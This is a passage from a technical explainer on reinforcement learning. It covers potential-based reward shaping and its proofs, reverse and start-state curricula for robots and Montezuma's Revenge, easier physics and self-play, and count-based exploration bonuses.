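in addition to the task reward. Without discounting, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 produce the bonuses and penalties of 3 points in Klassen's short line of positions.

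Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. This holds for every choice of Φ, even a random one.

### The proof

Let Q*(s, a) be the correct values that Q-learning tries to estimate. They satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

E stands for the average over the possible next states. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

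Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max ( Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q* − Φ on both sides and r + F as the reward. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so the optimal values in the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a state, so the best action stays the same.

Klassen points out that the values of any fixed policy also shift by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original. Without discounting, the proof also requires that the episode eventually ends under every policy.

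### Why a loop earns nothing extra

Adding up the discounted extra rewards over T steps gives

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All other potentials cancel out because the agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Without discounting, a loop therefore earns no net shaping reward.

With discounting, an agent can earn extra reward by looping, but no more than it would get anyway. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is −10 everywhere except at the goal, where it is 0. An agent that stands still earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 at every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 10 if it never moves. An agent that walks to the goal also collects a discounted total of 10 in extra rewards, however long it takes, and gets the task reward as well. The circling bicycle would therefore have gained nothing by circling if its extra reward had taken this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward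 Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the same point, that individual steps around a loop may earn a positive reward but no policy can raise its total by looping.

### What the converse claims

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting data features, restates. If the extra reward F cannot be derived from a potential, then for some environment and task reward, every optimal policy for the shaped task is suboptimal in the original task.

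For example, suppose a footballer can kick with either foot, the ball ends up in the same place, and the designer adds 1 for using the left foot. No potential can produce this bonus, because F depends only on the states before and after the kick. If the task reward is 0.5 higher for the right foot, the bonus changes the best choice from the right foot to the left.

So the converse applies to a designer who wants a guarantee without knowing anything about the task. Ng and colleagues limit their claim with the words "unless further assumptions are made". Other bonuses can be harmless. For example, a bonus for touching the ball isn't potential-based, but scoring is still the best policy if the bonus is small enough.

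### Turning a distant reward into immediate feedback

The theorem allows any potential, but some are much more useful than others. For example, Φ can be the optimal value of each square on a line where reaching the goal at the far end gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. A square d steps from the goal then has potential 0.9^(d−1), and the goal has potential 0.

A step towards the goal earns 0.9 × 0.9^(d−2) − 0.9^(d−1), which is 0. The last step earns the task reward of 1 but loses a potential of 1, so it also earns 0 in total. A step away earns 0.9 × 0.9^d − 0.9^(d−1), which is −0.19 × 0.9^(d−1).

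| Steps to the goal | Potential | Total reward for a step towards the goal | Total reward for a step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | −0.190 |
| 5 | 0.656 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0 | −0.074 |
| 20 | 0.135 | 0 | −0.026 |

The agent learns at once whether a move was correct, even if it has never seen the goal. If it starts with all its estimates at zero and always takes the action with the highest estimate, it tries the wrong direction at most once on each square. The penalty lowers the estimate for that direction below zero, while the estimate for the correct direction stays at zero. This agent reaches the goal on a line of 50 squares within 150 steps, compared with 2,500 on average for a random player. In the chain of 20 choices where every mistake ends the episode, it would succeed by its 21st episode instead of after about a million episodes.

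A designer who knew the optimal values wouldn't need to train an agent. Klassen concludes that a good potential approximates the optimal value.

Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, rewards were not discounted, and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. With this estimate as the potential, trying to move closer gives an average reward of 0 over most of the grid, and trying to move away gives −2. They also tried a potential half as large, which underestimates the number of steps needed to reach the goal. Agents learned faster with either potential than without shaping.

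In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was

Φ = −t (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of how many steps the task takes. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. Between flags the potential is the same everywhere, so it tells the agent nothing about where the next flag is. This crude potential also sped up learning, and so did a more finely tuned one.

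### The same effect from different starting values

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the extra reward F and starts with some estimates Q₀(s, a). The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

Suppose both agents go through the same experience, and that up to now their estimates have changed by the same amounts, Δ. For the shaped agent, the error term in the next Q-learning update is

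r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′) ] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

The unshaped agent has no Φ in its reward, but its estimates for s′ contain Φ(s′) and its estimate for s contains Φ(s), so its error term is the same. Since neither table has changed at the start, both change by the same amount at every update and always differ by exactly Φ(s).

That difference is the same for every action in a state. An ε-greedy agent only looks at which action has the highest estimate, so it behaves identically in both cases. So does an agent whose action probabilities depend only on the differences between estimates.

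For these agents, potential-based shaping only adds prior knowledge, in the form of an initial value estimate for each state that experience can correct. Wiewiora recommends that designers who store the estimates in a table initialize the table with the potentials and leave the reward unchanged. Starting values are harder to set in a neural network, so an extra reward may be the more convenient way to supply them.

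A misleading potential can greatly slow learning. Wiewiora notes that an agent may take exponentially long to find the goal if its initial estimates are too low, whereas estimates that are too high make it try everything, which takes only polynomial time if actions have predictable results. Suppose that for the robot at the wall from the previous section, Φ is minus the straight-line distance to the goal and γ is 0.99. The robot earns 0.02 per step for standing at the wall, two metres from the goal, and −0.079 for a first step along the detour, to a distance of 2.1 metres. Going round the wall is still the best policy, but until the robot discovers this, the shaping reward favours staying where it is.

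Policy gradient methods that use the full return gain even less from a potential. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the shaped return from any state is the ordinary return minus Φ(s). The potential is then a baseline, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the average direction of the update. In the long chain where Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved that the exact gradient is tiny, even a perfect potential would not make it larger. PPO and similar algorithms usually estimate returns from shorter stretches of play and a learned value function, so the extra rewards can guide them while that function is still inaccurate.

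Agents that plan only a short way ahead can gain the most from this shaping. In the line of squares, an agent that maximized only its next reward would walk straight to the goal. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues describe an earlier robotics project that used this property to train with a discount factor of zero. The agent had to look further ahead when the value function used for the potential was too inaccurate.

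### What happens when an episode ends

After the potentials cancel, the only remaining term that depends on the agent's behaviour is γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the final state. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* how this term can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards include 1,000γ for the first state and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1.

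Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. If the agent passes through the same state partway through another episode, the usual potential applies. Leaving out the extra reward on the last step isn't enough, because the agent would keep whatever potential it had built up before that step.

The checkpoint reward in Google Research Football has this problem because the team keeps its bonuses when a drill ends. Dribbling through all ten regions and losing the ball can therefore earn more than a promising shot. Without discounting, the bonuses equal the change in a potential that rises by 0.1 for each region the team reaches. A potential-based version would subtract the bonuses at the end of every drill, so the dribble would earn 0 in total and a shot that goes in 40% of the time would earn 0.4 on average.

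### Moving every potential up or down

Adding the same constant to every potential doesn't change the ranking of states, and in theory it doesn't matter. But Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that it can determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time.

They first trained Q-learning agents on a 25 × 25 grid with the optimal values as potentials, the best guidance a potential can give. Agents that started with all value estimates at −1 or at 1 had still not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned it quickly, but their performance took longer to settle, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed that.

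The reason lies in the first update. If all estimates start at the same value Q₀, trying an action raises its estimate only if

r + F > (1 − γ) Q₀

With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = −1, the right-hand side is −0.05. A wrong move with a reward of −0.03 is above that, so the agent raises its estimate of the move's value and repeats it. With Q₀ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the agent lowers its estimate of a correct move with a reward of 0 and turns to actions it hasn't tried.

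The designer can correct for this by shifting the potentials. Adding a constant c to the potential of every state except those that end an episode changes the extra reward by (γ − 1)c on every step but the last. For Q₀ = 1 and a reward only at the goal, the right shift is −1, which by Wiewiora's proof is the same as lowering the initial estimates from 1 to 0. In a second grid experiment with γ = 0.95, Müller and Kudenko tried several shifts for each of three values of Q₀. With a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched Q₀.

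The shift also changes the reward for ending an episode. When each step gave a reward of −1 and the estimates started at 0, the matching shift was −20. Since the final potential has to be 0, ending an episode then added roughly 20 to the reward, whether the agent had reached the goal or run out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs with this shift either succeeded very quickly or not at all.

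Müller and Kudenko also tested neural networks. In *Mountain Car*, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, and the agent loses 1 point per step. They used the car's speed as the potential. Only two of the shifts they tried produced agents that solved the task reliably, and the better one cancelled the penalty for each step. In *Cart Pole*, where an agent balances a pole and earns 1 point per step, shifts in one direction made learning faster and more reliable than without shaping, while shifts in the other direction left the agents almost unable to balance the pole.

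Discounting can also make the extra reward negative when the agent makes progress. Suppose a football agent's potential rises evenly from 0 at its own goal line to 1 at the opponent's, 100 metres away. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps per second, an agent that carries the ball forward from the halfway line at 4 metres per second earns 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.5, or about −0.001 per step. The extra reward is positive only above about 5 metres per second. Standing still earns even less, −0.005 per step, so the agent can eventually learn that running forward is better, but at first running may look worse than actions it hasn't tried. In their later experiments, Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially, which makes small improvements count for more.

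### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not know a good potential in advance but may be able to improve one during training, for example by using the agent's own value estimates. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the best policy still stays the same if the extra reward uses each potential as it was when the agent visited the state:

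F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrived in s′. When the agent leaves a state, it loses the same potential it gained on arriving, so the potentials still cancel out in the sum, except for that of the starting state. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the agent can converge even if the potential never does, contrary to what other researchers had believed. They demonstrated this with random potentials that kept changing.

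Wiewiora's equivalence doesn't hold when the potential changes over time, because the initial estimates can't reflect later changes. A changing potential can therefore keep influencing how the agent explores.

When several agents learn together, as in a football team, the guarantee is weaker. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. It can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, and some are better than others.

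A changing potential needs extra care when the agent learns from stored experience. Suppose the agent stored a step in which it stood still, and the potential of that state has since risen from 1 to 2. If the program updates only the potential on arrival, the shaping reward for that step becomes γ × 2 − 1, or 0.98 with γ = 0.99. In live play, the agent would lose the 2 again on its next step, but the stored step may never be followed by that loss. Bahrpeyma points out that such a mismatch invalidates the proof. Recalculating both potentials with the current Φ avoids the mismatch, but the reward then changes with every revision of Φ, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will adapt fast enough.

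Some attempts to extend the method have failed. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers published a way in 2015 to convert any bonus into a changing potential, but another group showed in 2022 that the conversion could alter the best policy. The 2022 group instead proposed gradually reducing the bonus to zero, so that the agent finishes training on the task reward alone.

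### How much practice can shaping save?

The invariance theorem doesn't include an estimate of how much time shaping saves. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) derive one for an agent that explores systematically when a designer supplies an approximate value for each state. Their algorithm uses these values to limit the agent's own value estimates and to reduce exploration bonuses in unpromising states, rather than adding a potential-based reward.

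Shaping reduces exploration by letting the agent ignore parts of the environment. Suppose the agent can earn 0.8 from its current position, and the designer estimates the value of a side passage at 0.3. If the true value is at most twice the estimate, the passage is worth no more than 0.6, and the agent can stop exploring everything behind it after a few visits. If the true value could be three times the estimate, the passage could be worth 0.9, which is more than 0.8, so the agent has to explore it.

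Gupta and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total reward the agent loses while it learns. The main term grows with the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of states that the designer's values can't rule out. By this term, halving the number of remaining states halves the number of episodes the agent needs to reach a given average performance. This happens in their example of a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side.

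Their simulations followed the same pattern. Shaping helped a lot in a double corridor, where half of the squares were irrelevant, but much less in a single corridor, where there was only one way to go. Inaccurate values did little harm on an open grid unless they were very inaccurate, but they slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where few routes led to the goal.

The comparison is with an agent that already explores well and so doesn't need exponential time to cross a long chain. Shaping can only save such an agent the visits to irrelevant states. A good potential can save far more for an agent that explores at random, as the chain of 20 choices shows. Bahrpeyma cites a theory from 2003 that fits random exploration better. In that theory, learning time depends on the size of a critical region rather than the whole environment when few decisions separate an action from the first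 informative reward.

### Why many rewards still lack this form

Gupta and colleagues write that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly rely on hand-made rewards that may change the best policy. Jeon and colleagues say the same of robotics, where most rewards depend only on the robot's current state or action. To test whether this matters, they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run at a commanded speed.

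They began with a basic reward for following the commands smoothly and without falling. They then added three terms, for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs, either as direct rewards at every step or as potentials. Each run simulated 4,096 robots for a total of about 98 million steps and took around half an hour.

Potentials made learning only marginally faster. Robots trained with the basic reward alone also learned to run, although their legs turned inward and they often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. The clearest advantage of potentials was easier tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their original values, the results changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. With large direct rewards, the robots concentrated on posture at the expense of running.

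Even in this experiment, the extra reward wasn't strictly potential-based. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the formula, so Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and gave up the guarantee. This adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the potential-based reward at each step, which is 1% of the new state's potential with their discount factor of 0.99. The Half Field Offense reward also leaves the discount factor out of its distance terms.

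A designer may also want the extra reward to change the best policy. With direct rewards, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target height, but with potentials it was 0.639 metres, because the robot gained nothing in the long run by staying at the target. Being free to depart from the target is useful if the height is only a hint that helps the robot learn to run. If the designer wants the robot to run at that height, the preference belongs in the task reward rather than in a potential.

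## Curricula: starting near the goal, easier tasks and weaker opponents

A curriculum is an alternative to adding rewards. It makes the existing reward easier to earn at first, then moves towards the real task as the agent improves. The agent has a high probability of earning the reward from the beginning, and the designer tries to keep that probability from falling sharply as the tasks get harder.

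*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum broadly enough to include tasks with different rewards. Its example is Quick Chess, which teaches children chess through a series of smaller games. The first game has only pawns on a five-by-five board. The second adds the king and a new objective, keeping the king alive.

### Starting one step from the end

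In the chain of N choices where every mistake ends the episode, a random player needs 2^N episodes on average to reach the reward. If the designer starts each episode one right action away from the reward, the agent needs only two episodes on average. Once it has learned that action, the designer moves the start back by one state. The agent now faces one unfamiliar choice followed by one it knows, so it again needs an average of two episodes. After N stages, and an average of 2N episodes in total, it has learned the whole chain from the real starting position.

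For N = 20, learning takes 40 episodes instead of about a million. In the football simulator, which has 19 actions, learning five actions in a row would take 95 episodes instead of 2.5 million if only one action were right at each step.

The number of steps grows faster than the number of episodes, because successful episodes get longer. A stage that starts k steps from the reward takes, on average, one failed episode of one step and one successful episode of k steps. The total is N(N + 3)/2 steps, or 230 for N = 20. This is why *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes the saving as a reduction from exponential to quadratic time. Salimans and Chen found the same pattern when they trained a policy gradient agent on the chain.

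The plateau after the first success also gets shorter. If the agent already makes all the later choices correctly, the choice it is practising improves as fast as it would if it were the only one in the task.

The figure of 2N episodes holds only if the designer knows the states along the route and can start an episode in any of them. The agent must also learn each action from a single success, never forget it and always take it afterwards. Even occasional deviations add many episodes in long tasks. If the agent makes each learned choice correctly only 95% of the time, the last stage of a 20-step chain takes about 5 episodes per success instead of 2, and the last stage of a 100-step chain takes about 320.

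In the ideal case, the agent spends only two episodes at the real starting position, but it needs 38 others to get there. Narvekar and colleagues point out that some comparisons leave out the time spent on easier tasks. A learning curve that begins after this preparation can make a curriculum look much faster than it was.

### Growing outwards from the goal

A designer who doesn't know the route can still start near the end if there is one known example of success. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, used this to teach a simulated robot arm to slide a ring onto a peg and to insert and turn a key. Their algorithm works as follows:

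1. Place the robot in a state where the task is complete, such as one with the key in its final position.
2. Let it take random actions for 50 steps and store every state it passes through. Repeat this until there are 10,000 states, and pick 200 of them as new starts.
3. Add 100 starts from earlier rounds and train the agent from this mixture, with a reward only for reaching the goal.
4. Keep the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2 with these in place of the goal.

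The starting positions move away from the goal as fast as the agent learns. Florensa and colleagues generate them by taking random actions, because positions chosen at random are often impossible. For example, a small change in a robot arm's joint angles can put its hand inside another object.

Agents trained from the beginning with starts spread evenly over the whole area succeeded from about 10% of starts in the ring task and 2% in the key task, essentially those where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, agents also learned to succeed from many distant starts. They learned more slowly when the algorithm skipped the selection in step 4 and continued from all starts, including those already mastered or still too hard.

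An agent can also learn the wrong behavior from its early successes. In a maze with evenly spread starts, some agents learned to reach the goal from only one side. Florensa and colleagues explain that the few successful episodes in an early batch could all come from the same side, and the policy then moved in that direction from everywhere. Starting near the goal makes this less likely, but not impossible. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, warn that the starts in any one round may be biased, so that the policy overfits to them or the curriculum expands more slowly. To counter this, they train several actor-critic agents at once and periodically exchange value networks between them.

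Step 3 includes 100 old starts because a neural network can lose a skill it no longer practises. An agent that starts further from the goal still has to pass through the final stages to succeed, but it may always arrive by the same path and lose the ability to finish from other positions.

The method also works only if random actions can lead from the goal back to the real starting positions. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) gives the example of a goal at the bottom of a cliff that the agent can't climb. If every route from the real start leads over the cliff, random actions from the goal never reach that start. Football has the same problem on a smaller scale, because no action takes the ball back out of the net, so the designer would have to begin with positions just before a goal.

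### Working backwards through a demonstration

A recording of one successful attempt solves the cliff problem because it contains states from before and after the fall. An agent that uses one is no longer learning from scratch, even if it never copies the recorded actions.

Salimans and Chen did this for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play earns the first reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording, with 1,024 copies of the game starting from slightly different moments. Whenever at least 20% of episodes scored as many points as the demonstrator had from the same moment, the program moved the starting point further back. To learn to fetch the first key, the agent started one jump away from it, later halfway up the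 ladder that leads to the key, then in front of a skull it had to jump over, and eventually at the game's normal starting position.

The agent was rewarded with the game's score rather than for imitating the recording, so it could learn to do things the demonstrator hadn't. It reached 74,500 points, collected more diamonds than the demonstrator, and used a key that reappears after some time, a feature Salimans and Chen hadn't known about.

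Even with this help, training took about 50 billion frames and two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen couldn't repeat it to see how reliable the method was. They also had to tune carefully how randomly the agent acted. An agent that acted too randomly made too many mistakes to complete the long game from its beginning, like the agent that is right 95% of the time in a 100-step chain. One that acted too predictably stopped discovering better actions. For the Atari games *Gravitar* and *Pitfall*, they found no settings that worked for the whole curriculum.

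The agent's skill was also fragile. When the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at every frame, the average score fell to about 10,000. Replacing 1% of the agent's actions with random ones reduced it to 8,400. Human players also lose points under such disturbances, but Salimans and Chen's informal impression was that they lose fewer. A random delay of up to 30 frames before the start did little harm, so the agent could handle a slightly different beginning but not constant deviations from the situations it had practised.

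### Thousands of stored starts

More recent methods prepare a large collection of starts before training. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, call their version OmniReset. A robot arm has to move an object to a target position, for example by pushing a peg into a hole or screwing a leg into a table. A program generates four kinds of starts:

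- The object lies somewhere on the table, and the gripper is somewhere else.
- The gripper is next to the object or touching it.
- The gripper holds the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its target, for example partly inserted, with the gripper beside it.

The program finds positions of the last kind by placing the object at its target and dislodging it with small random forces. This doesn't require a human demonstration or a path between the starting positions.

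During training, OmniReset chooses among all its stored starts with equal probability. The agents still learned roughly backwards, first succeeding from positions near the target and eventually from the table. This needed many parallel simulations. With fewer, agents made progress near the target but didn't learn the whole task. The best method Yin and colleagues compared with OmniReset was a curriculum built from 100 demonstrations, but in an easy version of the table-leg task it succeeded from a much narrower range of positions than OmniReset did.

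Equal sampling wastes many episodes on starts that the agent has already mastered or can't yet solve. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) therefore chooses starts by their recent success rate, a method it calls Success Guided Sampling, or SGS. Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaNIST*, use a particularly simple form of the rule to train one policy for 20 assembly tasks. They select each start with a probability proportional to

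ε + √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of recent episodes from this start that succeeded, and ε is a small positive number. The square root is the standard deviation of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is largest when success and failure are equally likely. The weight is ε + 0.5 when p = 0.5 and ε when p is 0 or 1. The table shows the result for ε = 0.01.

| Recent success rate p | Weight | Relative to a start that always fails |
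|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

If 1,000 of 32,768 starts have a success rate of 50% and all the others have a rate of 0% or 100%, about 62% of all episodes begin from those 1,000. With equal sampling, 3% would.

Without ε, training couldn't begin, because every start's recorded success rate is zero at first, so all the weights would be zero. Later, ε makes the agent occasionally retry starts that were once too hard. It also makes the agent return to starts it has mastered, which shows whether it has forgotten them. But if success from a start depends on luck, its success rate can stay near 50% indefinitely, and the rule will keep sending the agent back there even if it has nothing left to learn from that start.

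SGS helped most with the hardest tasks. In one, a robot arm had to pick up a nut and screw it onto a bolt with about six and a half turns. With about a million parallel simulations, agents trained with SGS succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 6% for equal sampling. On an easier task, inserting a rod into a hole, SGS worked with about 32,000 simulations, while equal sampling never succeeded. With about 256,000 simulations, both methods succeeded in about 98% of attempts.

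The exact target success rate seems less important. In tests with a four-legged robot on difficult terrain, the researchers varied the target from 33% to 90%, and average success stayed between 42% and 52%, with no clear trend.

No sampling rule can make up for a lack of starts near the target, however. When the researchers removed those starts from the rod task, success fell from at least 96% to zero. In many of the remaining starts, the robot already held the rod above the board, but the agent never learned to insert it from there.

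All of these methods require putting the environment into a chosen state. A simulator can do this instantly, but a real robot can't begin thousands of episodes with a nut halfway down a bolt. The usual solution is to train in simulation and then transfer the policy, though it can succeed less often on the real robot. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, policies that used camera images screwed on the nut in 89% of simulated attempts but only 18 of 48 real ones. They fitted a gear onto its shaft in 96% of simulated attempts and 47 of 50 real ones.

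### When the reward changes too

Changing only the starting states has a theoretical advantage similar to that of potential-based shaping. A policy that is the best possible from every start in a collection remains so however often each start is used. Florensa and colleagues note that the best policy for the curriculum is therefore also the best for the real task, as long as both include the same starts. As with shaping, the agent may still not find that policy. The equivalence may also fail if the curriculum stops before it reaches the real starting positions.

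The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the reward, and several of these methods make some.

| Method | How it chooses starts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Florensa and colleagues | Outwards from a goal state | Reaching the goal |
| Salimans and Chen | Backwards through a recording | The game's score |
| Yin and colleagues (OmniReset) | Stored, equally likely | Success, plus rewards for moving the gripper to the object and the object to its target, and penalties for jerky or unsafe behaviour |
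| *A Balanced Data Diet* (SGS), assembly tasks | Stored, favouring intermediate success | Success, plus small penalties for failure and for large or fast movements |

OmniReset's results therefore don't show what stored starts achieve with a sparse reward alone. SGS's assembly results are better evidence, because its additional terms don't reward progress towards the target.

A distance reward can even interfere with a curriculum. When Florensa and colleagues added a distance-to-goal penalty to their method, it made little difference in the ring task but considerably worsened learning in the key task, where the robot has to turn the key one way, push it forward and turn it back. The agent didn't need the extra guidance near the goal, and further away the distance was a poor guide to what it should do next.

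### Easier physics

A designer can also keep the starting positions and change the simulation's physics. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) began with altered physics and gradually changed it to the real physics. *Shaping in Practice* (Heim, Ruppert and colleagues, 2017) compares changing the physics to using training wheels.

Heim and colleagues tried an easier task on a real robot, a single leg attached to a boom. Its policy consisted of just two numbers, which determined how the hip swung back and forth, so they could test settings across the whole permitted range. The reward was the average speed, and attempts that could damage the robot earned nothing. At the full weight of 600 grams, 20% of the range earned any reward. When they took off some of the load, reducing the weight to 415 grams, 46% did. Choosing settings at random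 would then earn a first reward after about two attempts on average instead of five.

The best settings for the light robot were only just inside the range that worked at full weight, so an agent that had not quite finished learning could easily have received no reward once the weight was restored. Heim and colleagues therefore added a stage at 505 grams, where a wide range of settings around the lightest robot's best ones earned rewards. Successful training through all three stages typically took about ten minutes. It needed no special starting states, which makes this kind of curriculum practical for real robots.

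Easier physics isn't always necessary. The main nut-and-bolt experiments in *A Balanced Data Diet* began in zero gravity and increased it whenever the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time. A later run with normal gravity throughout did almost as well, at 69.4% compared with 70.2%.

If the easier physics never becomes realistic, the agent may learn to rely on it. OmniReset's simulated gripper had a friction coefficient of 100, so almost any grip held the object firmly, including grips that would fail in reality. SGS identified this as a major obstacle to using the policies on real robots. But training from scratch with coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 was unstable or failed, so SGS used 2, the lowest value tested that trained reliably.

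### Opponents that improve with the agent

In a competitive game, the easiest way to raise the chance of winning is to weaken the opponent. Google Research Football has a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that changes how quickly the built-in team reacts and makes decisions. The easy, medium and hard opponents correspond to 0.05, 0.6 and 0.95, but a designer can also increase the difficulty in smaller steps.

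In self-play, the agent plays against itself or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves along with it. Narvekar and colleagues count self-play as a form of curriculum and note that landmark programs, from TD-Gammon in backgammon to AlphaGo in Go, used curricula implicitly. In a game without draws, two equal players each win half the time, and the SGS rule used by Zhang and colleagues gives the most weight at that win rate.

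In football, though, two evenly matched teams that act at random may draw most of their matches 0–0 and get no reward. Self-play means they don't face a much stronger team, but they still have to get the ball into the goal by accident. Starting close to the goal is probably more useful than self-play for getting the first goals.

Self-play can also generate tasks instead of matches. Catacora Ocana and colleagues describe a version in which one agent, the setter, moves to some state, and another, the imitator, has to reach the same state. The setter earns a reward when the imitator fails, which encourages it to look for tasks just beyond the imitator's ability. When Florensa and colleagues tried a version of this in a maze, the setter often got stuck proposing poor starting positions, and the other agent learned very little.

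An agent that trains against a single opponent may learn only how to beat that opponent. Kurach and colleagues trained one football agent, A, against the medium built-in team, and then a second, B, against a fixed copy of A. Averaged over five repetitions, A beat the built-in team by 4.25 goals and B beat A by 11.93. But B lost to the built-in team by an average of 0.27 goals, when adding the two margins would have predicted a win by about 16.

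B had presumably learned to exploit weaknesses that A had and the built-in team didn't. Its training score didn't show this because it measured only how well B played against A. In self-play the opponent keeps changing, but an agent can still specialise in beating its current version and forget how to handle others. Keeping older opponents in training, as Florensa and colleagues did with old starts, can reduce this risk. Designers can detect the problem by testing the agent against teams it has never trained with.

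## Rewarding novelty when the score gives no signal

An exploration bonus is extra reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent. Unlike a reward for approaching the ball, it doesn't require the designer to know what counts as progress. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, call this kind of reward intrinsic and require that it make no assumptions about what the agent's observations mean. The same bonus can therefore work in a football match or a maze. The agent maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards:

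r = e + βi

Here e is the task reward, i is the bonus and β sets its weight. The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

i = 1/√N(s)

If the bonus for the Nth visit to a state is 1/√N, the first visit earns 1, the hundredth 0.1 and the ten-thousandth 0.01. The square root is used because the error of an average over N observations also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that a bonus shrinking as fast as 1/N can lead to too little exploration.

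In the chain of 20 choices where every mistake ends the episode, the furthest state the agent has reached is the one it has visited least. Reaching that state earns the largest bonus, so the agent can learn to return there and try the next choice, instead of having to guess all 20 choices correctly in one episode.

The agent keeps this kind of bonus when it leaves the state, so the bonus isn't potential-based and can change which policy is best. In a small world the bonus fades as the visit counts grow, but a large video game can supply new situations throughout training.

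### The first key in Montezuma's Revenge

The 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for exploration bonuses. The player moves through rooms full of traps, and the first level has 24 rooms. To earn the first 100 points, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, scored 0 after 200 million frames with ε-greedy exploration.

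Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that poor exploration doesn't fully explain that score. With one action every four frames, 200 million frames are 50 million steps. At the rate Salimans and Chen give for random play, a random player would find the key about 100 times in that time. DQN probably found it less often, because it acts at random only occasionally after the early part of training. But slow learning from rare successes may also have contributed to the score.

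Later agents got further without any bonus. When Burda and colleagues trained PPO on the game's score alone for 1.97 billion frames, it averaged 2,497 points. More training didn't seem to help much, since *Go-Explore* lists agents without exploration bonuses that trained for up to 22 billion frames, scored 2,500 or less and never finished the first level.

### Counting screens that never repeat

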